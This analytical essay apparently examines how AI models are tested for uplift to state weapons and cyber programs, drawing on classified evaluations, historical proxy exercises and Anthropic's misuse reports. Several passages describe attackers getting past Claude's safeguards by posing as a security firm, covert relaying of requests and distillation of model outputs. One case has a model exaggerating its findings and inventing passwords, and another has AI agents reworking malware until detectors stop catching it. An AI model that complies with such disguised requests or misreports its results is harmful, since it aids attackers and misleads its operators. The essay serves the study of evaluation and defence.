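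Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but asks what result would have changed it. Anthropic had a numerical criterion for the virology trial in February, but for the November exercises he saw no clear statement of how much time saved, or how high a feasibility score, would have put the model over the threshold. Without one, an outsider can't tell whether the model passed narrowly or easily, and the company can keep finding reasons to say the model hasn't reached the threshold yet. He also doubts that these tests would detect when somebody works out how to overcome the models' remaining weaknesses.

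Sixteen people working for 16 hours provide 256 person-hours, while a state operation in RAND's fourth tier takes about 200,000. Even with a fixed criterion, an evaluator would have to decide how a feasibility score of 3 after 256 person-hours relates to what a state program could achieve with almost 800 times as much labour and with experiments to correct its mistakes.

### What other developers promise

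Other developers' policies also cover skilled users, but the 2025 wordings below do not mention state weapons programs. OpenAI's highest level for biology applies to a model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole process without human involvement. Google DeepMind's policy refers to actors with low to medium resources. Meta's policy lists separate outcomes for people of low or moderate skill who make known weapons and for highly skilled people who make more destructive or new ones.

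Google DeepMind's description is about resources and Meta's is about skill, and an actor may have one without the other.

OpenAI and Microsoft at least say that the effort put into a test should relate to the attacker. OpenAI aims to approximate everything the adversary in its threat model could get out of the model, so the quality of the test depends on how strong an adversary OpenAI assumes. Its gpt-oss study went further toward this aim than most, although OpenAI still judged the result by how much it would help novices. Microsoft relies on extrapolation but gives few details of the attacker's resources.

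Developers' tests often seem to be a loose match for well-resourced actors. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* counted the types of biological test in three developers' published reports. Automatically graded questions with fixed answers made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's tests, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. These tests involve no human users, so they don't measure what a team with money and experience could do. The count treats every test equally, though a single trial with experts can take far more work than a dozen sets of questions.

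## Classified evaluations

A government weapons laboratory can compare a model's answers with real weapon designs, which a company testing its own models does not have. A classified evaluation uses secret information, secure government systems or staff with security clearances. One of the best-documented examples took place in the 1960s and did not involve AI.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the Livermore laboratory set out to test whether a country without access to nuclear secrets could design its own bomb. American analysts called whichever state might next acquire nuclear weapons the "Nth country". Livermore chose David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience, to play that country's scientists. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year.

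The rules appear in the *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967), much of which the US government still withholds. The physicists could read only public material. They put every technical question in writing to a committee of senior Livermore scientists, who stood in for the country's engineers and experimenters. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, Livermore insisted on written exchanges because a raised eyebrow might have revealed something. The physicists also had to assume that their country could make any material into any shape, so the exercise did not test manufacturing.

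Livermore had planned for the work to take one year. It took about two and a half, much of it part-time, and came to three person-years. That is about 6,000 hours, slightly less than an operation in RAND's third tier but 23 times the labour of either of the 16-person exercises with Mythos 5.2. The team did not have a complete first design until December 1965, so an evaluator who stopped the work after the planned year would have recorded a failure. Late in 1965 the physicists thought the final version was "a month or two" away, but they did not submit it until September 1966.

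Nobody built the bomb, so Livermore scientists judged it by calculation. Dobson later recalled that Frank, who edited the report, had told the team it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. The State Department called the design workable in a notice. The team was less good at predicting the bomb's performance. Two Livermore reviewers used computer programs the team had lacked, got different answers, and thought the team's confidence in the expected yield was unwarranted.

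The experiment showed that three able physicists could do this part of the work from public sources, so the secrecy of bomb designs was not a strong barrier even then. But Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since these three ranked in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates.

In Livermore's Nth Country Experiment, three physicists designed a nuclear bomb, but this did not show that a state could build one. Most of the expense was in producing plutonium. Livermore estimated that a typical plant would cost $60 million, employ several hundred people, and cost about $10 million a year to run, in the prices of the time. The three physicists would have been a tiny part of such a program.

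Even as a test of design, the experiment imitated a state program imperfectly. The task was harder in some ways, because the physicists could not discuss ideas with experienced colleagues or learn from building the parts. They also chose the harder of two known types of bomb, partly because it was the more interesting problem, though the reviewers remarked that a government might care more about quick results. Senior weapons scientists played the support staff and the team worked inside a weapons laboratory, which made the task easier. The physicists recorded possible leaks, including a puzzling paperweight on a colleague's desk.

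### What secrecy adds to a test

At Livermore, people with access to secrets graded work done by people without it. A test of an AI model can divide the work in the same way. When a model gives a confident answer about how a warhead behaves, an uncleared grader can compare it only with published sources. The grader may therefore accept a wrong answer that sounds expert, or mistake a correct one that goes beyond the literature for an invention. A cleared grader may already know the answer, or can check it with a classified design code.

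The results of a classified evaluation may also have to be secret. Telling a company which of its model's answers were right would confirm the secrets in them, so a laboratory may be able to give the company only a general verdict. Under American law, new information about nuclear weapon design is also secret from the moment anyone creates it, even if all the sources were public. Livermore's physicists received clearances partly for this reason. A company that got a good design from its model might therefore have secret information it had no right to keep.

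Intelligence can help establish the baseline, which outsiders cannot measure. An agency might know from intercepted messages that a foreign program has material and engineers but keeps failing at one step. The agency's evaluators could then test the model on that step instead of on weapons work in general. This would be about the most direct test possible of uplift for a particular state, though it would be only as good as the intelligence.

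For cyber tests, a government can let its own hackers attack its own networks. Unlike a simulated range, these networks have real users, equipment accumulated over years, and staff who watch for intruders.

Cleared specialists can also say whether a model would have saved them time on work they have done, but there are too few of them for a large trial. The United States had about 50 good bomb designers in the late 1980s, slightly fewer than the 56 people a trial would need to reliably detect a rise in success from 10 to 50 percent.

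### The nuclear tests of Claude

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the US nuclear stockpile, began assessing Claude in April 2024. Anthropic says it sought the partnership because nuclear information is so sensitive that a private company would find it hard to evaluate nuclear risks alone. NNSA staff then red-teamed Claude models in a secure environment for a year, far longer than most tests last, although Anthropic's account does not give the number of staff or the hours they worked.

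The account also leaves out how much Claude helped the red-teamers. Anthropic did publish a filter that came out of the work. NNSA compiled a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy, and kept the list at a secrecy level that allowed Anthropic to see it. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier that labels conversations as they happen.

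NNSA and Anthropic tested the filter on synthetic prompts because neither could share its real data: NNSA had to protect secrets, and Anthropic had to protect its users' privacy. NNSA supplied examples, Anthropic generated hundreds of test prompts from them, and NNSA checked whether the filter's labels were right. Anthropic made changes and repeated the process. In preliminary testing, the filter detected 94.8 percent of the prompts about nuclear weapons and flagged none of the harmless ones.

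Those figures are weaker evidence about false alarms than they seem. The filter labelled 96.2 percent of all the prompts correctly, which implies that about 73 percent of them were harmful, whereas nearly all real conversations are harmless. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and zero false alarms in 80 is consistent with a true rate of nearly 4 percent.

Once Anthropic began using the filter, it raised some false alarms. It flagged conversations that were only about events in the Middle East that had put nuclear weapons in the news. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. The filter also caught test prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know it was running. These prompts are better evidence than the synthetic ones because they were not written to test the filter.

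The filter would do little against a state that had stolen the weights, but the red-teaming could still be informative about that threat, because the state might have specialists like NNSA's.

### The 2026 US framework for cyber tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, also has access to secure government systems. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that CAISI will test their models in classified environments. NIST (2026) says only that the agreements "support" such testing, not that any has taken place.

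NIST adds that developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, and that evaluators from across the government may take part. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes a taskforce with experts from the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the National Institutes of Health and the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US signals intelligence. CAISI could therefore have a weapons specialist and an NSA hacker test the same unrestricted model, which a private evaluator could hardly arrange.

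The following month, President Trump gave the NSA a central role in cyber tests. His executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directed several agencies to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

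The order does not authorise compulsory licensing. However, Breaking Defense (2026) points out that companies cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment. If a developer refused to cooperate, the NSA would presumably have to test the version on sale, with its safeguards in place, and might underestimate the model's capabilities.

The administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but kept the benchmarks and thresholds classified. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the framework itself is not classified and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, but that the White House did not publish it. Officials then met these and other companies, but Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the White House announced no agreements afterwards. The framework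 was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Keeping the test questions secret prevents developers from training models on them and foreign services from studying them to learn which methods of attack the NSA knows about.

Thirty days is enough time for some cyber tests. At the median speed of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, an evaluator could complete 46 runs in sequence, and many more in parallel. Thirty days is probably too short to build an accurate copy of a foreign network, but the NSA could build such copies in advance, reuse them for each new model, and keep testing after the release. The framework covers only hacking, so it does not help with the harder problem of testing for weapons programs.

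### The NSA and Mythos

On 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner told a Senate Banking Committee hearing that an AI tool had broken into classified US systems. The tool was Anthropic's Mythos. Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, attributed the information to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and US Cyber Command. According to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*, Warner was arguing for compulsory testing of advanced models before release.

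Twelve days later, an unnamed US official gave a milder account to the Associated Press, whose story WGAU published as *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The official said Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had run the tests together through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's initiative for securing critical software.

| Who | Where | What they said |
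|---|---|---|
| Warner, citing Rudd | Senate hearing, 11 June | Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems", in hours instead of weeks |
| Unnamed US official | Associated Press, 23 June | Mythos found certain flaws within hours, but this does not mean it could exploit them in that time |
| Shashank Joshi, who had quoted Warner in *The Economist* | Post on X | It would be a mistake to take the claim literally, because the result surely depended on other tools and "very particular conditions" |
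| NSA and Anthropic | Replies to the Associated Press | No comment |

The official and Warner agree that Mythos did something important within hours, but disagree about whether it broke in or only found weaknesses. Warner was repeating what someone had told him, in support of a policy he wanted, while the official's account is more specific but anonymous. The milder claim, that Mythos found weaknesses, is safer to rely on. Some social media users went further than Warner and wrote that the NSA had confirmed a breach, but this was an authorised test.

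More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives also told the government in a letter that the Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, the Associated Press reports. They had a reason to play down the danger, because they were asking the government to lift restrictions on the models. The letter was about the models in general, not the secret test.

Even the milder claim is significant, because the testers broke into real, highly secure systems rather than simulations. But it is hard to judge what this means for a foreign state without knowing what access and information the testers started with. If they already had user accounts, network plans or software code, the result applies to a state that already has an insider. A break-in from outside would be much more alarming. It is also not publicly known whether defenders were watching. Warner contrasted hours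 with weeks, which suggests that the NSA had a human baseline in mind, but the agency has not published one.

### Testing with one country's experts

The NSA comes closer than any private evaluator to having a state's resources, because it belongs to a state that conducts cyber operations. It could have some of its own hackers use a model alongside their usual tools and secret stock of software flaws, and compare their results with those of colleagues working without the model. But it would probably assign only a few people to the test for a few weeks, while a rival might put hundreds to work on a target it cared about.

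Such a test would also measure uplift for the United States, which could be quite different from uplift for a rival. A model that taught NSA hackers nothing might greatly help a weaker service that lacked one kind of specialist. The test could also overstate a rival's uplift if American experts knew better what to ask and so got more out of the model than the rival's staff could. Intelligence about the rival would help evaluators correct for these differences, but outside estimates can be very wrong, as they were for Iraq's nuclear program.

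Livermore avoided part of this problem by giving the work to physicists who knew no secrets. Evaluators could repeat the experiment with two or more pairs of such teams, give one team in each pair a model, and have weapons scientists grade all the designs. This would show more clearly than any published test how much a model would help a country with good physicists and no secret data. But if the new experiment took as long as the original, the model would be long out of date by the time the results were ready.

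### Trusting results that outsiders cannot see

Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. When Anthropic publishes a trial, outsiders can object that it had too few experts or too small a budget, as the reviewers of Mythos 5.1 did, but nobody outside the government can raise such objections to the NSA's classified benchmarks.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside validation. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as assessors. These centres have secure facilities and technical staff and do not depend on money from AI developers. They could catch technical errors without revealing secrets. But they work under contract for the Defense Department, to which the NSA belongs, so they would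 be more independent of the companies than of the government.

CAISI's work might also become less public. According to The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), officials told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments until the administration carried out the executive order. If so, the halt was incomplete, because CAISI and its British counterpart published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July.

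A government could publish more without revealing secrets. The declassified parts of the Livermore report include the team's size, how long it worked, the rules and some of the reviewers' criticisms, which is enough to judge how closely the team resembled a state. The NSA could release similar facts about the Mythos test, such as the number of testers and whether they began inside the network, perhaps without naming any flaws.

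### Losing access to a model

Classified evaluations also depend on a working relationship between a government and a company. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Claude, and Anthropic refused to drop its bans on fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass surveillance. Salem (2026) reports in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, with six months to phase it out, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the company a supply chain risk. NNSA said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology. The review put the nuclear tests in doubt, although they had not caused the dispute.

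Cooperation continued elsewhere, with intelligence agencies testing Mythos by June. On 12 June, the administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In response, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. Straight Arrow reports that the order also cut off AISI, one of the few foreign evaluators able to check American companies' claims. The interruption seems to have been short, because AISI was running Mythos 5 on its cyber ranges by late July. A foreign program that uses downloaded weights does not risk losing access in this way.

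## Proxy tests and observed use by states

Most evaluators rely on proxy tests, which replace something they cannot use with something similar. The substitute may be a task, such as growing a harmless organism instead of a dangerous one; a team, such as university scientists instead of a state's specialists; or a target, such as a simulated network instead of a foreign ministry's.

Some evidence needs no substitute, because AI companies occasionally catch people who work for states using their models.

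### What makes a proxy informative

A good proxy test has the same bottleneck as the real task. If a weapons program's slowest step is producing material, a model that gets better at explaining the theory will score higher on a test of that skill but would barely speed up the program.

The proxy should also rank models in the same order as the real task would. An evaluator checking whether a new model is more dangerous than the last one can still use the proxy if every score is too high, as long as the order is right. Proxies do not always get the order right. Anthropic's automated biology tests and its virology trial ranked Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 in opposite orders. A government laboratory could check a proxy by running several models through both the proxy and a classified task. If the orders agreed, companies could use the proxy without seeing any secrets, though the laboratory would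 have to repeat the check as models changed.

Finally, the evaluator should know whether the proxy is easier or harder than the real task. A model that fails a proxy that is easier in every respect would probably fail the real task with the same resources, and success on a proxy that is harder in every respect carries over to the real task. Most proxies are easier in some respects and harder in others, so evaluators can't safely draw either conclusion from them.

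The table applies these conditions to three current tests. The first is a set of simulated military tasks that Anthropic published in September 2026. Models either located people using fragments of information or engineered drones to strike a moving target. Anthropic notes that such work has typically needed experienced analysts or highly trained engineers.

| Substitute | Test | Same bottleneck? | Right order of models? | Direction of error |
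|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Anthropic's simulated military tasks | Yes, if a program lacks engineers; no, if it lacks parts or a test range | Unknown | Probably too easy, because simulations omit many practical failures |
| Team | The crop-disease exercise, with generalists in place of specialists | Yes, for specialist knowledge; no, for laboratory work | Unknown, because every team used the same model | Unclear: planning is easier than doing, but 16 hours is very short |
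| Target | Zero Energy, the UK institute's simulated company | Yes, for finding a route through the network; no, for staying hidden | Only partly, because the two best models always succeed | Unclear: nobody defended the network, but the models had no human help |

None of the three meets every condition. The direction of error is clearest for the simulated military tasks, so a failure there would be more informative than a success.

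### Project Bacchus

In the late 1990s the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA) ran a secret exercise called Project Bacchus (officially BACUS) to find out how hard it would be to build a germ-production plant from commercial parts, and whether intelligence services would notice it.

*Secret Nevada lab used off-the-shelf products to create anthrax* (Lowy, 2001) gives the fullest account of the plant, which a small group of microbiologists and engineers set up in an old recreation hall at the Nevada Test Site for about $1.6 million. They had experience common in the pharmaceutical and pesticide industries, and none was an expert in biological weapons. Within weeks they produced significant quantities of harmless bacteria related to the one that causes anthrax, not anthrax itself as the title says. They made batches in November 1999 and August 2000, according to AlterNet's *A Visit to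 a Government Germ Factory* (2001). A spokeswoman for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency would not tell AlterNet how many people had worked there, but she said someone with no technical background would have found the work difficult.

Jay Davis, who had headed the agency, told Lowy that the team neither processed the bacteria into a usable weapon nor tried to spread them, because officials did not want to violate the Biological Weapons Convention. However, a research centre led by two former senators wrote in a 2011 report card that the team made "high-quality weaponized" material. emptywheel's *Project BACUS Facility at Dugway Has Both Fermentation and Weaponization Capabilities* (2011) quotes that passage and notes that the centre took its account from a book, though the article puts the plant in the wrong state. Davis's version is more likely to be right because he oversaw the project.

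*U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001) first reported that Pentagon officials had concluded a terrorist group or hostile state could easily build such a plant. Davis thought terrorists could use one to grow enough anthrax to kill perhaps 10,000 people in a large city, but he called spreading it a key hurdle.

The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that trained people with modest funds could complete one stage. Aum Shinrikyo failed with about six times as much money as the Nevada team, but it had to work with dangerous organisms and hide from the police, while the Nevada team grew harmless bacteria on a guarded government site.

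The Nevada team in Bacchus was too skilled to represent a real terrorist group. The arms-control scholar Milton Leitenberg, whose work the Carnegie Endowment (2006) summarises, saw no justification for crediting such groups with biological skills they do not have. The team was also much too small to represent a state with hundreds of specialists and its own factories, so a state could presumably do at least as well.

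The detection test had a clearer bias, because the people placing the sensors knew exactly where the plant was, while inspectors looking for a secret plant would not. If the sensors still detected nothing unusual, a hidden plant would probably be even harder to find. Craig Smith, a bioterrorism specialist, told Lowy that the plant had no significant "signature", meaning no sign that would raise an alarm. However, this result, the most useful one from the exercise, remains uncertain, because DTRA's spokeswoman refused to tell AlterNet whether there had been any signatures, and *Nevada Test Site*, a page by GlobalSecurity.org, says that the public does not know whether the sensors worked.

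A different team would still have made some errors. In *Biological Threat Assessment*, Tucker warns of "mirror-imaging", the assumption that an adversary would approach a technical problem as the analyst would. Tucker was criticising American research on hypothetical new pathogens, but an AI evaluator who decides in advance which route to a weapon to test can make the same mistake.

Even this limited imitation was controversial. Miller and colleagues reported that the Pentagon had not told the White House about the plant. Brugger writes in *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* that after their story appeared, the US government insisted that the plant and two related projects were legal, but a former arms-control lawyer called that reading of the treaty a "gross misrepresentation".

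### Eligible Receiver 97

In June 1997, during a four-day exercise called Eligible Receiver 97, a team led by the NSA attacked US military computers while playing North Korean, Iranian and Cuban forces. The attackers were substitutes, but the networks belonged to the US military and its own staff had to respond. According to Security Magazine's *Four Days in June*, the attacks on power grids and emergency phone lines in eight cities were a tabletop game, but the break-in at US Pacific Command was real.

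*Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018) describes the exercise using declassified documents but does not give the team's size. The attackers used off-the-shelf equipment and tools commonly available on the internet. Keith Abernethy, who chose their targets, said they had the defenders "on the run" by the third day while using only about 30 percent of what they could have. They got far enough into the networks to seriously degrade military command and control.

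Officials concluded that the Pentagon's arrangements could not cope with a fast-moving attack. They sped up plans for a system of alert levels for computer networks. In December 1998 the Pentagon created its first joint cyber command, a forerunner of US Cyber Command.

A few months after Eligible Receiver, hackers broke into military computers in an incident investigators named Solar Sunrise, which gave a rare chance to compare a proxy with a real attack. A declassified briefing by the Joint Chiefs of Staff said the incident had "confirmed" the exercise's findings. The military still had unresolved legal problems and no effective warning system, and its intrusion detection was insufficient, according to the text published by the National Security Archive. However, the intruders were teenagers, not agents of a hostile state.

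Eligible Receiver correctly showed that the defences were weak. It could not show whether North Korea or Iran was able to exploit that weakness, because the NSA's staff may have been far more skilled than either country's hackers. The result was also only a lower bound on what a service like the NSA could do, since the team had held back most of its methods. An exercise can therefore give a government good reason to repair its networks even if it is a poor guide to what any particular enemy can do.

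### Attack tests at banks

Financial regulators routinely use tests that imitate serious attackers. The Bank of England introduced its CBEST scheme in 2014, and the European Central Bank published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. In a TIBER-EU test, specialists first study which criminals or states might attack a particular bank and how those attackers usually work. Testers then try the same methods on the bank's live systems, typically for about three months. Only a few people at the bank know about the test, so its security staff respond as they would to a real intrusion.

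The European Central Bank acknowledges in the framework that testers have less time and money than some real attackers and must obey legal and ethical limits. The framework partly compensates for this by allowing a "leg-up". If the testers cannot get past a stage in the time available, the few people at the tested bank who know about the test can give them information or access that an attacker with more time might have obtained. The final report records which steps needed this help.

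AI evaluators could use leg-ups to study a state's resources one at a time. They might run a model against a network without help, then with a plan of the network, and then with both the plan and a stolen password. Comparing the results would show how much each resource adds. The router error in Zero Energy was an accidental leg-up, but every model had it, so nobody can tell how much it contributed.

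A leg-up can give testers a password for a test network, but not tacit knowledge. Bank tests also depend on what investigators know about earlier attacks, so the tests are likely to imitate the attackers who were easiest to catch.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed hackers using Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The company was highly confident that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. It spent ten days mapping the operation, banned the accounts as it found them, and published a report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, that November.

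The group built software that divided each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to several copies of Claude. Human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps. They got the model to help by claiming to work for a legitimate security company. In one example, the model took one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

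Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In its shorter account, Anthropic says people had to make perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reports that outside researchers doubted the 90 percent figure. Even if the figure is accurate, it measures how the group divided the work, not uplift. A group that gives 90 percent of its work to a model may already have been able to do all of it with more staff.

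Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful break-ins. If that means five, about one target in six was breached, though some of the other attacks might have succeeded if Anthropic had not banned the accounts. The model also often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made things up, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as secret discoveries, so the operators had to check its claims. A test that automatically confirms each success would not measure that work.

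A real state-sponsored group ran the campaign against real targets, so the evidence did not depend on how closely a test team resembled such a group. But Anthropic could not know what the group would have achieved without Claude. The group relied mostly on open-source hacking tools, perhaps because it lacked better ones or preferred not to reveal them to an American company.

### The September 2026 threat report

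Anthropic's next major disclosure about use by states, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It describes two cases in which models did things that most tests omit.

In one case, Russian-speaking hackers attacked more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine. Anthropic's attribution was consistent with public reports linking them to Midnight Blizzard, a group with ties to the Russian state. The hackers used AI agents to help conceal their malware. The agents monitored whether security products were detecting it, and when one did, they changed the malware and tried again until the products no longer recognised it.

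A weapons cell in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software and run a flight simulation. The cell then test-fired a rocket, which apparently failed, and within hours its members were asking Claude why. The case illustrates the likely error in simulated weapons tests, which may not predict how a weapon performs in the field.

The same document contains five cases of biological research that Anthropic thought could support weapons development. Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions.

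| Research | Link to a state | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| Making a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity | State-sponsored grant, with work planned at a military institute | Filters blocked the first requests; Claude later edited research documents |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | None specified | Helped with planning, data analysis and writing, using only weaker models |
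| How relatives of the smallpox virus evade the immune system | Laboratory associated with a state | Drafted an entire grant application in about an hour |
| Designing molecules based on animal venoms | State-supported program | Helped build a collection of toxins and a system for designing new ones |
| Redesigning toxins by computer | National research program | Helped with the research and with deliberately vague progress reports |

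Four of the five cases are explicitly linked to a state through funding, institutions or research programs, but governments also fund a great deal of ordinary science. Only the first case involves a military institute. Anthropic describes the people involved as working scientists and says, "We do not assert that they intended harm."

The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Andrew Weber, a security expert who read the findings before publication, calling the cases examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. He may be right about some of them, but Anthropic did not publish enough evidence to establish it. Weber goes further than the company, which concluded that state actors "of concern" are linked to significant research with both peaceful and harmful uses, and that they routinely get around its controls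 to use Claude.

Getting around those controls is weak evidence of a weapons program. Anthropic does not offer Claude in some countries, so a cancer researcher there would also have to disguise their connection to use it. Asking for vague progress reports is more suspicious, although a scientist might do that to protect an unpublished discovery. Innocent-looking cases are also harder to dismiss because secrecy can keep a scientist from knowing that a project's sponsors want a weapon. Most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet Biopreparat program believed their work was basic or defensive.

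Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity connected with hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It had chosen the five cases, by contrast, because they were notable.

The cases provide little evidence of how much Claude helped. Anthropic judged Claude's help with the bird flu research to be mainly clerical, partly because its filters had confined the researcher to weaker models. As in the espionage campaign, there was no comparison with similar researchers who did not have Claude.

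### What developers cannot see

An AI company can detect misuse only on services it can monitor, so it has no record of what a state does with stolen, open or home-built models. Even some customers of Anthropic's own models are hard to observe. The platform behind the mosquito-borne virus research used a service that did not retain the contents of conversations, and its developers used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse.

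This creates a selection effect, because the users whom companies detect are not typical of all users. Suppose N state projects use AI, a fraction s of them use a company's monitored service, and the company detects a fraction d of those. It will find about

N × s × d

projects. The table shows how many projects there would be if the company found ten, under three sets of invented assumptions.

| Share that use the monitored service | Share of those that the company detects | Total projects |
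|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 25 |
| 50% | 20% | 100 |
| 10% | 10% | 1,000 |

The company would see the same ten projects in each case. A rise from ten to 20 would not show that more states were using AI either, because the company might have become better at finding such projects.

The observed cases also probably over-represent weaker or less careful programs. A state with good computers and engineers can run its most sensitive work on its own machines and use foreign services for routine tasks. Some work already appears to be divided this way. A researcher whom Anthropic linked to Chinese military institutions used Claude to build targeting software and connected it to a separate model on an internal network. In Mali, a consultant apparently working with the state intelligence service used Claude to build a surveillance system that ran on local models. Anthropic banned the consultant's account,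 but the finished system did not depend on it.

Anthropic also found that the Chinese company Moonshot was secretly forwarding some of its customers' requests to Claude. One customer, who Anthropic thought probably had ties to the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage of a particular person and believed they were using Moonshot's own model. If Moonshot had answered the request itself, Anthropic would not have seen it. Outsiders don't know how many similar requests stay inside Chinese companies.

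Outsiders can also copy a model's abilities into models that its developer cannot monitor. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 in which operators affiliated with Alibaba, another Chinese company, used Claude's answers to help train their own models. In Anthropic's research, a model trained this way could gain dangerous abilities even when the copied conversations contained little about dangerous subjects. Claude's safeguards do not carry over to models trained this way.

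Detected use is at best a lower bound on how much states use AI, and only if the company has identified the users correctly. The 2025 campaign is a lower bound on what at least one state-sponsored group could do with the Claude models of the time. The five biology cases are a lower bound on state-linked research with possible military uses, but not on biological weapons programs, because some or all of the researchers may have had peaceful aims. Anthropic found no malicious use of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one attempt to copy their abilities. That could mean that the safeguards work, that state users chose easier options, or that some went undetected.

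Observed cases of state use can still help evaluators design better proxy tests. Evaluators could test whether a model can diagnose a failed experiment or help an intruder stay hidden, since people have already asked models for both. But if evaluators copy only the cases that companies detect, their tests will mostly represent states that use foreign commercial models, and may miss what the best-equipped programs do with their own models.
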